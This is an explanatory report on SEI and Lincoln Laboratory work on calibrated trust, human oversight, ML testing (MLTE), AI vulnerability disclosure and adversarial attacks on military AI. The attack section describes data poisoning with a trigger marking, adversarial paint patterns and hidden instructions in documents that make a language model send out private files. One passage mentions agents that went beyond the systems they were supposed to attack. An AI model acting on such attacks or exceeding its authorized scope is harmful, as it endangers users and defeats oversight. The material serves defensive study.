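SEI took up the same problem in 2023, when it and the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (2024) reports that no established standards existed for measuring calibrated trust in AI. The center was supposed to develop them through case studies in which people operated the systems in live and simulated settings.

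An Army laboratory did much of the work with soldiers. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers in all. The events began with a tabletop war game and went on to mock battles, a virtual environment and live firing, with armed drones and four-legged robots. The researchers thought existing questionnaires, including TOAST, missed what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle and drew most of their data from civilians or from young service members with little operational experience. They wrote new questions comparing the AI with a "battle buddy" on matters such as covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties.

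Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the new survey might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The answers fell into four factors. Three covered how well the system functioned and followed the mission plan, how dangerous or negligent it was, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust but, oddly, ran in the opposite direction from the others.

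The live-fire event came closest to testing calibration, because the researchers assigned 18 soldiers to groups whose drones differed in how well they performed. The event ended when all three drones broke. Equipment also malfunctioned in a separate trial with an armed robot, and only four of the six soldiers completed a practice round. Broken equipment is a realistic reason to lose trust, but these failures left the researchers with very little data. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still processing their recordings and did not report whether soldiers' trust matched the reliability of any system.

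CaTE also published a guidebook in April 2025 on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), it covers both how trustworthy a system is and how much its operators trust it. But in September 2025, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still described the Pentagon's models and measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature."

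### A good partner that nobody liked

Lincoln Laboratory researchers and colleagues from the Air Force's AI accelerator at MIT used the card game Hanabi to study trust. Two players cooperate to build five piles of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and each hint reveals only which of a partner's cards share a color or number, so good players have to work out why their partner gave a particular hint.

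Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed human-written rules. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Agents that learn by playing only with copies of themselves often develop signals that no one else understands, and Other-Play's training was meant to prevent this. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

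Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and more reliable, and thought it was the better player. They rated the two about equally only on mental workload, and some reported a low workload with Other-Play because they had given up trying to cooperate with it. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one of them complained.

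Some players preferred the partner with which they had done much worse. One scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Two others who came within a point of a perfect game with Other-Play did the same. These cases are hand-picked, but across all the games, people's ratings of how well their partner was playing did not correlate significantly with the score.

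The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognizing familiar situations, which is harder with an unpredictable partner. Other-Play was also trained on the assumption that its partners had prepared in the same way, but human players usually agree on conventions beforehand and discuss the game afterward.

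People rejected a partner that did them no measurable harm, but this was not necessarily disuse. With only 29 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in scores. Preferring a predictable partner may also be sensible. A player who understands SmartBot can notice when it is about to make a mistake, and an operator in combat would want that ability even if average performance were somewhat lower. The experiment does show that a test needs to measure both scores and users' approval, because neither can be inferred from the other.

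Other-Play was the only learned agent in the experiment, so people might react differently to other learned agents. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 people to look for measurable properties that make people see AI agents as better or worse teammates. They first measured the agents without human players, using task performance, information theory and game theory, and then compared those measurements with people's preferences. Measurements that reliably predicted those preferences would let developers screen out unpopular agents before recruiting people to play with them.

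### Checking the rules before the robot moves

If a learned system is hard to predict, engineers can restrict it with explicit rules and have a person check those rules in advance. Engineers often write these rules in a formal language such as signal temporal logic, which states what must be true and when. Many researchers call such rules "interpretable." *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), also from Lincoln Laboratory, reviewed 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but the papers' own authors.

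They ran such a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 situations from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a set of rules for the blue team's robots, and judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. A participant could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed a plan that would lose.

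For example, a rule might be

F[0,20](at the flag) ∧ G[0,20](not touching a red robot).

F means "at some time" and G means "at all times," here during the first 20 steps. The rule is invalid, although it looks sensible and many winning plans obey it. Blue must also bring the flag home, so a robot that reached the flag and stayed there would obey the rule without winning. To discover this, the checker has to look for a plan that obeys the rule without winning, because finding one that wins doesn't show that the rule is valid.

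Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50 percent on average. People tended to get the valid sets right, but when the rules allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. In some of those wrong answers, people may have rejected the rules for the wrong reason, which would do less harm in practice than approving them. Still, Siu and colleagues found a clear bias toward approval, and they suspect that many people stopped looking after finding one winning plan.

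Neither translating the symbols into English nor showing the rules as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better. But their confidence was high and about the same whether they were right or wrong, so a supervisor could not have used it to decide which answers to double-check.

These results don't show how often professional safety reviewers would make errors. The participants were new to the task, they earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and a mistake would hurt nobody. Even the experts rarely check rules by hand in their normal work. But the rules were much simpler than those a real mobile robot would need. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people sample runs alongside the rules, asking them to choose the valid set from several, and training them to look for violations,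 as auditors do. They had not yet tested any of these remedies.

### How much safety does a human check add?

Human review, which people often cite when defending an AI system, is useful only to the extent that the reviewer catches the system's mistakes. In the detector example, 20 of the 100 alerts were false. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the false alerts leaves four, and one who approves everything leaves all 20, but in both cases the records would show that a person had reviewed every alert.

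A reviewer's success rate in easy cases can also overstate how well they will do in harder ones. If a truck looks like a tank to the detector because the light is poor, it may also look like a tank to a reviewer watching the same video. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of false alerts in training might therefore catch far fewer in the field. The second sensor in the earlier example helped because it gave the operator different information.

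Lincoln Laboratory's logic study suggests that people may approve unsafe rules even when they have the full text and as much time as they want, and that expertise offers only partial protection. Its Hanabi study suggests that operators may turn against a system for reasons other than poor results. Each study undermines an assumption behind military oversight, but neither involved a person supervising a weapon, so they can't establish how often such oversight fails. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment," yet an operator with the authority to stop a weapon may still be unable to tell when to do so.

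A test of oversight should therefore measure the person and the machine together. Testers could insert known errors into a system's output, then count how many errors the operators catch and how many correct outputs they reject. They would need to do this under realistic time pressure and after long stretches without errors, when attention drifts. TOAST could help explain the results, for example if operators who missed most of the errors had also said they understood the system's limits.

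Most of this evidence comes from simple tools and specialized game-playing programs, which are quite unlike today's language models. Newer studies do not necessarily test language models either. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops new questionnaires about cooperation and includes a Hanabi study in which 94 people played with another person, a rule-based program and a reinforcement-learning agent.

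A language model can explain its choices in plain English, which Other-Play could not. Explanations might have spared the Hanabi players much of their frustration, but they could also make it harder for people to calibrate their trust. Porter and Fealing cite a 2019 study by Nourani and colleagues, which found that explanations that made sense to people could change how accurate a system seemed, regardless of its actual accuracy. An operator may therefore trust a model more because it explains itself well, even if its answers are no more reliable.

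## What is AI engineering, as the Software Engineering Institute defines it?

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) uses the term AI engineering for the work of removing as many of a system's mistakes as possible before it reaches the person watching it, who may not notice them. *SEI Webcasts* (2021) defines it broadly as an emerging discipline that develops tools, systems and processes for applying AI in real-world contexts. Much of the work consists of adapting software engineering practices, such as written requirements and repeatable tests, to programs whose behavior comes partly from training data.

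### Why a good model can fail in the field

Data scientists usually train a model on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on others they held back. This shows how well the model does on similar data, but not whether it will fit on the computer that has to run it, respond in time, or cope with pictures from a cheaper camera. Those things depend on the rest of the system, which the model's developers may know little about. Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023), in *MLTEing Models*, give the example of data scientists who deliver a model that is accurate enough for the job but too slow to use.

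SEI researchers call this kind of problem a mismatch. It occurs when people working on different parts of a system make incorrect assumptions about the other parts. Grace Lewis and two SEI colleagues studied mismatches in the Pentagon, elsewhere in government and in industry. In the conference talk *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, Lewis (2024) named the lack of test cases and data as one of the largest sources of mismatch. Model developers had no requirements to test against and no representative test data. The software engineers who received the models didn't know how to test them and had no documentation to work from.

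The SEI team sorted the information people need to share into eight descriptors, including the training data, the trained model and the production environment, and wrote a tool that checks for conflicts. For example, if developers trained a detector on color images but the camera in the field is infrared, the descriptions should reveal the mismatch before anyone installs the detector.

It is much less clear how often projects fail for such reasons. SEI said in its webcast that around 85 percent of AI projects never get from concept to implementation, but it cited only "recent estimates." Even if that figure is right, some of those projects were probably experiments that should have ended, and others may have run out of money.

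### The national initiative and its three pillars

In October 2020 the Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2020) announced that it would lead a national initiative to advance AI engineering for defense and national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, funded and guided the initiative. SEI said that developers often deployed AI quickly and that the results were hard to replicate, verify and validate. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, expected the work to help create a framework for testing AI (AIwire, 2020). SEI set up a division for AI engineering the next year (Carnegie Mellon University, *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director*, 2021).

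SEI divides the field into three "pillars": human-centered, scalable, and robust and secure AI. It had published white papers on them by July 2021, as Edwards (2021) reported in *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2021) list practices under each pillar.

**Human-centered AI.** Designers should understand the context in which people use a system, notice when it changes, and plan how people and machines will work together. Suppose analysts use a detector to search recorded video, and a patrol then starts using it on live video. A false alarm that once wasted a minute of an analyst's time may now send soldiers down the wrong road. The software may be working as before, so it is unclear who would notice the change and order new tests. SEI's center for calibrated trust works on a related problem.

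**Scalable AI** covers managing data and models at scale, spreading AI development and deployment across an organization, and building algorithms and infrastructure that can grow. One team can look after a single model by hand, but an organization with 200 models has to know which version is on which vehicle, what data went into it, and when it was last tested. When a team retrains a model for a new region, the organization also has to decide how much of the old test evidence still applies, and there is no general rule for that.

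**Robust and secure AI** should work reliably when conditions are uncertain or an enemy interferes. The practices cover robustness, design against security threats, and testing. Much of the difficulty is in measurement. In *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (2022), Turri, Dzombak and colleagues argue that testers often rely on incomplete metrics and work apart from the people responsible for other stages of a system's life. The paper proposes six questions to guide a broader testing strategy.

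The goals also conflict. In another presentation, Carnegie Mellon University (2021) listed quantities that engineers have to trade off, including accuracy, robustness, the cost of computing, interpretability, and the size, weight and power of the device. The pillars are a useful checklist, but they don't specify how much accuracy to give up to save memory, so someone has to decide that for each project.

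### How MLTE turns a vague requirement into a test

SEI's Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt") is a procedure for settling it, with free software that supports each step. In *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE)*, Dotterrer recalls starting the project with classmates at Carnegie Mellon and colleagues at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. An SEI team now develops it.

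First, the people building the model negotiate with the people who will own or use the system, and they record what they agree on a "negotiation card." MLTE's template has fields for the system's goals, how to measure them, the baseline the model has to beat, the computer it will run on, and any limits on using the data. It also has separate fields for the risks of a false alarm and a miss. In the sample entries, which concern matching voice recordings, a false alarm gives an analyst extra work, while a miss could mean losing information crucial to an investigation.

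The team then writes each requirement as a quality attribute scenario, a format that software architects already used. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, give it six parts. For a drone that looks for vehicles, "it should work at dusk" might become:

- Stimulus: a picture of a road with vehicles on it.
- Source: the drone's own camera.
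- Environment: normal flight in the half hour after sunset.
- Artifact: the detector.
- Response: the detector marks each vehicle.
- Response measure: it marks at least 90 percent of them.

Testers can now work out what data to collect, what conditions to reproduce, and what counts as a pass, none of which was clear from the original wording.

In the first phase of testing, developers check the model against the agreed baseline and keep retraining it until it does better. In the second, they test it against the needs of the whole system, such as speed, memory use and tolerance of bad images. The current version of MLTE stores the code, data and results as evidence and generates a report from them. The stakeholders then either accept the model or negotiate again. When someone updates the model later, testers can rerun the same tests to see whether anything got worse.

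Brower-Sinning and colleagues illustrate the method with an app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. The model has to be right at least 90 percent of the time in every section of the garden, so high accuracy among the roses can't make up for low accuracy among the succulents. It also has to run on cheap loaned devices, using no more than 30 percent of the processor and 512 megabytes of memory.

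### Testing a detector for a small drone

The same approach works for a military detector. In this invented example, a drone flies at 20 meters a second and needs a new result every 2 meters, so the detector has 100 milliseconds to process each picture. The drone's computer has 512 megabytes of memory available for the detector. The team has two candidate models.

| Requirement | Limit | Large model | Small model |
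|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found by day | At least 90% | 96% | 93% |
| Vehicles found at dusk | At least 90% | 92% | 84% |
| Time per picture on the drone | At most 100 ms | 240 ms | 70 ms |
| Memory on the drone | At most 512 MB | 1,400 MB | 380 MB |

A team that looked only at accuracy would deliver the large model, and the drone couldn't run it. The small model runs on the drone but misses too many vehicles at dusk. The team could retrain it on more dusk pictures, or install a bigger computer and accept shorter flights. It could also restrict the drone to daytime, but that would change the mission, so the developers can't make the choice alone. This is a good reason to have the users at the negotiation.

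Suppose the team retrains the small model and it passes by finding 181 of 200 vehicles at dusk, or 90.5 percent. A model whose true rate is only 88 percent would still have about a 23 percent chance of finding at least the 180 needed to pass. If the team tested four such models independently, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above 90 percent, the team would need the model to find about 188 of the 200. The team should also keep some pictures back for a final test, because developers who retest on the same pictures gradually fit the model to them.

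False alarms are harder to test. The unit might tolerate two an hour. The drone takes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the detector can raise a false alarm on no more than one picture in 18,000. By the arithmetic used earlier for clean test runs, the team would need about 54,000 independent pictures with no false alarms to show this with 95 percent confidence. The drone could take that many in an hour and a half, but successive pictures of the same field are hardly independent, so the team would need many flights over different ground.

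### What a passing report can miss

A measurable requirement can still be a poor test. Brower-Sinning and colleagues want the flower app to do as well on blurred pictures as on sharp ones, and check this with a standard statistical test for a difference between two groups. If the model passes whenever that test finds no significant difference, it is easier to pass with less data. A fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent would not be significant with 50 pictures of each kind, but clearly would be with 500 of each. It would be better to state the largest acceptable fall and require evidence that the real one is smaller.

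Another scenario requires the app to return a heat map with each answer, showing which pixels mattered most. The model passes if it returns the map, even if nobody checks that visitors understand it or that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

MLTE also covers only the conditions that someone at the negotiation thinks of. The developers of the self-driving car in IDA's example would probably not have written a scenario about cliff roads. IDA's decision models are more likely to expose such a weakness. The two methods could work well together, since testers who learn from a decision model that a detector relies on engine heat can add a scenario with a cold tank.

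When a model fails, the MLTE process allows the team to revisit the requirements as well as the model. Changing the requirements is sometimes right, because customers do ask for impossible things. But a contractor who is behind schedule has an interest in weaker requirements. Reviewers should therefore compare the final card with the original and ask who agreed to each change.

### Evaluating language models for high-stakes work

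Language models are harder to fit into this scheme, since one model can do thousands of tasks, many of which have no single correct answer. The White House had asked ODNI to explore uses for language models in intelligence work, and ODNI sponsored a study at the Software Engineering Institute, the Mayflower Project, from May to September 2023.

In June 2026 the Software Engineering Institute released an episode of *SEI Podcasts* titled *An LLM Evaluation Framework for High-Stakes AI*. The framework comes from a team led by Violet Turri, who also led the 2022 paper on measuring more than accuracy. According to the episode's description, the framework responds to teams' need for rigorous ways to evaluate systems built on language models, from customer service chatbots to intelligence analysis tools. The description stresses whether such a system can reliably deliver a service, which is a different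 question from how many benchmark items the underlying model gets right.

Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2025) explain the difference with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after its crew has replaced every plank. The answer is no if "same" refers to the material and yes if it refers to the function. Likewise, nobody can answer "Are language models trustworthy?" without first specifying what they are evaluating and what they mean by trustworthy.

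SEI had already addressed part of this with OpenAI in a white paper on testing language models for cybersecurity. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways to Evaluate Large Language Models* lists the white paper's four main recommendations: define the real-world task, represent it appropriately, make the evaluation robust, and frame the results appropriately.

They apply equally to a model that summarizes intelligence reports. The task might be to condense 30 reports into a page without dropping a warning. To represent this task properly, testers would use reports of realistic length that sometimes contradict each other, not multiple-choice questions. To test robustness, they could reword the instructions and run each case several times, because a model may give different answers to the same request. They would then report how often summaries of this kind omitted a warning,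 without claiming that the model "understands intelligence."

Suppose a model answers 95 percent of factual questions correctly on a benchmark. If a summary depends on ten such facts and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 60 percent of the time. But errors may cluster, and some won't matter, so neither figure reliably predicts how good the summaries will be, and the headquarters has to test the summaries directly.

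Someone must then judge those summaries, and scoring is still the weak point of any such method. SEI and OpenAI acknowledged that scoring practical tests would require new rubrics of correctness. Two experienced analysts may disagree about whether a missing detail was important. A team can write "omits no important warning" on a negotiation card, but until it agrees on what counts as important, that requirement is as vague as asking for a detector that "should work at dusk."

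### Have programs that used AI engineering done better?

SEI's main argument for AI engineering is that these practices already work for ordinary software and that AI teams often skip them. In a 2024 SEI press release, *New SEI Tool Enhances Machine Learning Model Test and Evaluation*, Lewis blamed poor testing for many model failures in production. Late failures are expensive, especially if the team has to collect new data and retrain the model.

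Users of MLTE seem to like it. Brower-Sinning and colleagues describe an unnamed organization where several teams adopted it because many of their models were failing during integration, testing and operations. Developers and product owners reported that it made data scientists think about more than accuracy, identified more requirements, and caught failures during testing that would otherwise have appeared in production. Lewis also reported "very positive feedback and results" from the Army's AI center.

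This is encouraging but weak evidence. The Army center helped create MLTE, so it is not a neutral judge. In 2023 Maffey and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed an empirical evaluation and planned to interview practitioners. The 2024 paper claims fewer failures in production but gives no before-and-after counts and no comparison with teams that didn't use MLTE. Teams that adopt a new process may also have better managers or more money than those that don't. There appears to be no public evidence that programs using SEI's approach did better because of it.

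Some of the practices hardly need a trial. It is plainly better to learn early that a 1,400-megabyte model won't fit on a computer with 512 megabytes available. But SEI does need evidence for the larger claim that the whole process, with its meetings, cards and reports, saves more trouble than it causes and leads to fewer failures on missions. For now, AI engineering looks like a set of sensible practices that SEI hopes to turn into a discipline.

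Lewis has proposed measuring the benefit by the time from the end of developmental testing until a system has passed all its operational tests. A follow-on project called Continuum would aim to shorten that time by extending MLTE across contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that each group of testers could reuse the previous group's evidence.

That measure would show whether MLTE prevents late surprises, but it leaves out the extra work MLTE requires at the start. A program could also improve its figure by running fewer operational tests. Lewis intends to cut only the unnecessary ones, but testers often can't tell in advance which test will expose a problem. A fair comparison would count time from the start of development, along with the failures that units find after fielding.

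Such a study would have to be fairly large. If half of all models normally failed at integration and MLTE cut that to a quarter, researchers would need nearly 60 projects with MLTE and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Pentagon's 2021 inventory listed several times that many AI projects, so there are probably enough. But project managers would have to agree to record failures in the same way.

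## How does the Software Engineering Institute deal with attacks on AI systems and flaws in AI software?

Careful engineering will not remove every flaw from an AI system, and an enemy will look for the ones that remain. SEI's experience with such flaws comes from its CERT division, which it set up in response to the Morris worm and which handles flaws in all kinds of software. Since 2023 SEI has also run a response team for AI, which uses most of CERT's methods.

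### How CERT coordinates repairs

In the early years of computer security, some researchers published flaws as soon as they found them, and some companies denied that the flaws existed. According to Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, researchers had little incentive to report flaws, and people often treated them as attackers. CERT helped replace these practices with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which people who know about a flaw tell those who can fix it and inform the public later, usually once a fix is ready.

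*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. An incident is an actual or attempted violation. For example, an unlocked door is a vulnerability, while a burglary or attempted burglary is an incident.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a small drone obeys commands from any radio nearby. The guide's six phases would go roughly like this:

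1. The researcher finds the flaw.
2. The researcher reports it to the manufacturer or to CERT.
3. Whoever receives the report checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. The manufacturer writes and tests a fix.
5. The manufacturer or CERT publishes the flaw and the fix.
6. The drone's owners install the fix.

A coordinator is most useful when a flaw affects several companies. If five manufacturers bought the same radio software, the researcher who finds a flaw in it may know about only one of them. CERT can look for the others and get all five to publish their fixes on the same day. Otherwise, the first company to publish would expose the other four companies' customers.

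When to publish a flaw is often contentious. Publishing before there is a fix helps attackers, but silence is also risky, because someone else may find the same flaw and tell nobody. Householder and colleagues write that CERT has found no single right answer in three decades of experience. CERT is not a regulator and can't order a company to fix anything, so much of its leverage comes from the prospect of publication.

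### The AI Security Incident Response Team

SEI's AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) started work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). The team focuses on AI that defense and national security organizations use. It counts three kinds of flaw as AI vulnerabilities: ordinary software flaws in AI systems, weaknesses in the machine learning itself, and flaws that let an attack combine the two. One ordinary software flaw it has discussed is a memory leak in the code that runs models on graphics processors, which can expose sensitive information.

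The definition of an AI incident is less settled. CERT's general definition of an incident includes failed attacks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper with two co-authors from CERT, defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. This definition does not require an attacker. If a drone mistakes a bus for a tank because of poor light and harm follows, that is an incident under the paper's definition, but a security team may not count it as one.

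#### From finder to fix

People who find a flaw in an AI system can report it to AISIRT through the form that CERT uses for other software, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. In 2026 they got another way to report flaws, FLARE-AI, an open-source website that Longpre and colleagues built. It turns answers to a questionnaire into a standard machine-readable report and sends it to the organizations the finder chooses.

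One of those destinations is VINCE, CERT's online system for handling cases. Staff from CERT and AISIRT review the report there and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their own products. They can also assign the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog that gives each flaw a standard identifier. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, SEI's Lauren McIlvenny says that people who find a flaw often report it to a single vendor and don't check whether other products share it. CERT has checked for shared flaws for decades.

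But Longpre and colleagues, who consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, found that AI researchers were less aware of coordinators like CERT than software security experts were. They also compared 12 reporting systems. CERT's was one of only three that accepted anonymous reports, and it took reports about any company's products, but it had 13 required fields, while FLARE-AI has six.

People who find flaws in AI software also need a way to report them to the vendor. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36 percent offered no way to report a flaw and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. Companies that accept reports still may not act on them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave describes leading AI developers that listen to outside testers but dispute how serious a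 finding is and set their own timetable for responding.

#### What the team has learned

SEI does not appear to have published the number of cases AISIRT has handled. At a security conference in 2024, McIlvenny and a colleague, Gregory Touhill, presented lessons from the team's first six months. They reported that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, that they occur throughout a system and not only in the model, and that the complexity of AI systems makes faults harder to diagnose. They also said that tools for finding vulnerabilities were not yet good enough. They recommended security training designed for AI developers and having friendly testers attack systems throughout development.

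Counts of each type of case would help outsiders judge the first of these lessons. CERT's existing process would suit AI very well if nine in ten reports concerned memory leaks and missing passwords, but it would need bigger changes if most concerned the behavior of trained models. McIlvenny estimated in 2024 that at least 20 percent of the team's structure would have to change, so its leaders did not think they could copy CERT exactly.

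### Making a model learn, do or reveal the wrong thing

SEI sorts attacks on machine learning by whether they make a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. OODA Loop's *The Challenges of and Defending Against Adversarial Machine Learning* reproduces this scheme.

- **Learn:** An enemy slips pictures into a detector's training data that show tanks with a certain marking, labeled as trucks. The detector learns to ignore tanks with that marking.
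- **Do:** The training data is sound, but the enemy paints a pattern on its vehicles that makes a drone classify them as civilian infrastructure. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* gives this example and points out that the enemy doesn't have to hack anything.
- **Reveal:** A language model trained on classified reports repeats part of one to a user who has no clearance to read it.

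The scheme is useful because different attacks require different defenses. A program office can protect training data by controlling where it comes from, well before soldiers use the system, but it has much less control over what an enemy paints on a truck to fool it. To prevent leaks, the office can keep secrets out of the training data or restrict who may query the model.

Attacks on learning are especially hard to catch by testing. If none of the test pictures contains the marking, the poisoned detector may score as well as a clean one. RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* ranks training data as the greatest overall risk of the components it examined, partly because one poisoned dataset can affect every system trained on it.

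The categories can overlap. A document might contain hidden instructions that make a language model send a private file to a stranger, so that the model both does and reveals the wrong thing. The scheme also leaves out the ordinary software around the model, which an attacker will use if it is the easiest way in. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by SEI researchers, criticizes security testers for tending to cover either the model or the software around it, but not both. It draws on a review of 69 papers about conventional cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component, while the AI teams reported no scanning of the wider system and no conventional exploits.

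### Why a trained model is harder to patch

Many flaws in ordinary software each come from a specific mistake. The drone that obeys any radio, for example, doesn't check who is sending the command. A programmer can add that check, test it and release the new version, and the rest of the program should work as before.

A flaw in a trained detector can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. The detector's response to a painted pattern depends on a huge number of values that it also uses to recognize everything else, so retraining it against one pattern may, as Porter and colleagues warned, damage its other abilities and still leave it open to a different pattern. Sinha and colleagues write that researchers have studied such altered images for more than a decade but made little progress in protecting image classifiers from them.

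Retraining often makes an attack less likely to work without making it impossible. Suppose it cuts an attack's success rate against a language model from 40 percent to 2 percent, a twentyfold improvement. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Copies are another problem. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the values that determine its behavior), anyone can keep running the old version. Other companies may have built products on it, and the developer may not know who they are.

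Conventional computer systems have some flaws like this. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers consider impossible to patch in general, and the protocol that routes traffic between networks on the internet, which is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about and add safeguards that make others harder. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, which means assuming that someone will fool the model and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage. For instance, a language model that only has to summarize email doesn't need permission to send any.

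This advice is sensible, but it works best when the model has a narrow task. A drone's detector identifies what is on the ground, and no permission setting can make up for a wrong identification, though a second sensor of a different kind might.

### Does AI need its own disclosure system?

SEI researchers were asking how AI flaws would fit into the CVE catalog before the response team existed. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) considered whether to assign CVE numbers to learning algorithms or to trained models. A single entry for an algorithm might cover thousands of products and give their owners very little information. Numbering each trained model separately could produce thousands of entries for one weakness, plus another every time a developer retrains a model.

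Sinha and colleagues would call a general weakness in AI systems a class, and each specific case of it in a product a vulnerability. Security specialists already do this for ordinary software, where "failure to check a password" is a class and that fault in one drone is a vulnerability.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that AI flaws need their own disclosure process. It defines a flaw as any unexpected behavior outside a model's defined intent and scope, including failures that no attacker caused. A detector that stops working in snow has such a flaw, which matters to a soldier whether or not a security team would accept a report of it. SEI's researchers reply that attackers don't distinguish between AI problems and software problems, so handling them separately would leave gaps.

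Both sides have a point, and FLARE-AI is a reasonable compromise, since it accepts all kinds of flaws and passes them to existing organizations. It doesn't solve the problem of timing, though. CERT can pressure a company by preparing to publish, but if the company has no fix, publication mostly helps attackers. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer deadlines and more coordination for these cases, but that would also leave users uninformed for longer.

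SEI may face its own conflict over whether to disclose flaws in AI systems. Carnegie Mellon University's job notice *AI Security Software Engineer* (2026) lists "counter AI applications" among the work of CERT's AI security team, a phrase that usually refers to ways of defeating an opponent's AI. Detectors built in different countries can share the same weaknesses, so a military sponsor might prefer to keep quiet about a flaw that CERT would normally help vendors fix. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

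### Testing language models as hackers

Attackers can also use AI as a tool. In February 2024, SEI and OpenAI published their white paper on testing language models for cybersecurity, which started from the premise that exams were a poor test. One early study had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from the first generation of ChatGPT, did extremely well on a common exam for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. But co-author Sam Perl said, in Carnegie Mellon University's account, that a model may contain a lot of knowledge without being able to apply it in the right order.

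The paper separated theoretical knowledge, which an exam can measure, from practical and applied knowledge. In a practical test, a model might have to solve one self-contained security problem. In an applied test, it would receive a broad goal, such as getting into a company's network, and have to work out the steps itself.

Several of the paper's 14 recommendations, which SEI summarized in a piece republished by OODA Loop, address ways that tests can produce misleading results. Testers should decide how to grade answers before they see any. They should check whether the model's training data already described the flaw it is supposed to discover, since such data often includes public vulnerability reports. A model that finds a flaw in one short function may not find one in a real web application whose code it can't see. The paper also recommends that testers say whether they are measuring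 capability or risk, because risk depends on who would use the model and against whom.

Parts of the paper were soon out of date. In 2024 its SEI authors expected language models to assist human security staff rather than work alone, and no software existed for running enough realistic tests. Developers now test models by having them attack working computer systems, and some agents have gone beyond the systems they were supposed to attack. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues cited real attackers who had used AI to automate parts of their operations.

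AI also finds flaws in real software on a large scale. According to The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, Anthropic's Project Glasswing produced more than 23,000 findings, which had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. In a wider count of flaws found by AI, attackers had exploited about 1.3 percent, roughly the usual rate. This supports the paper's distinction between capability and risk, although the figures can't include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

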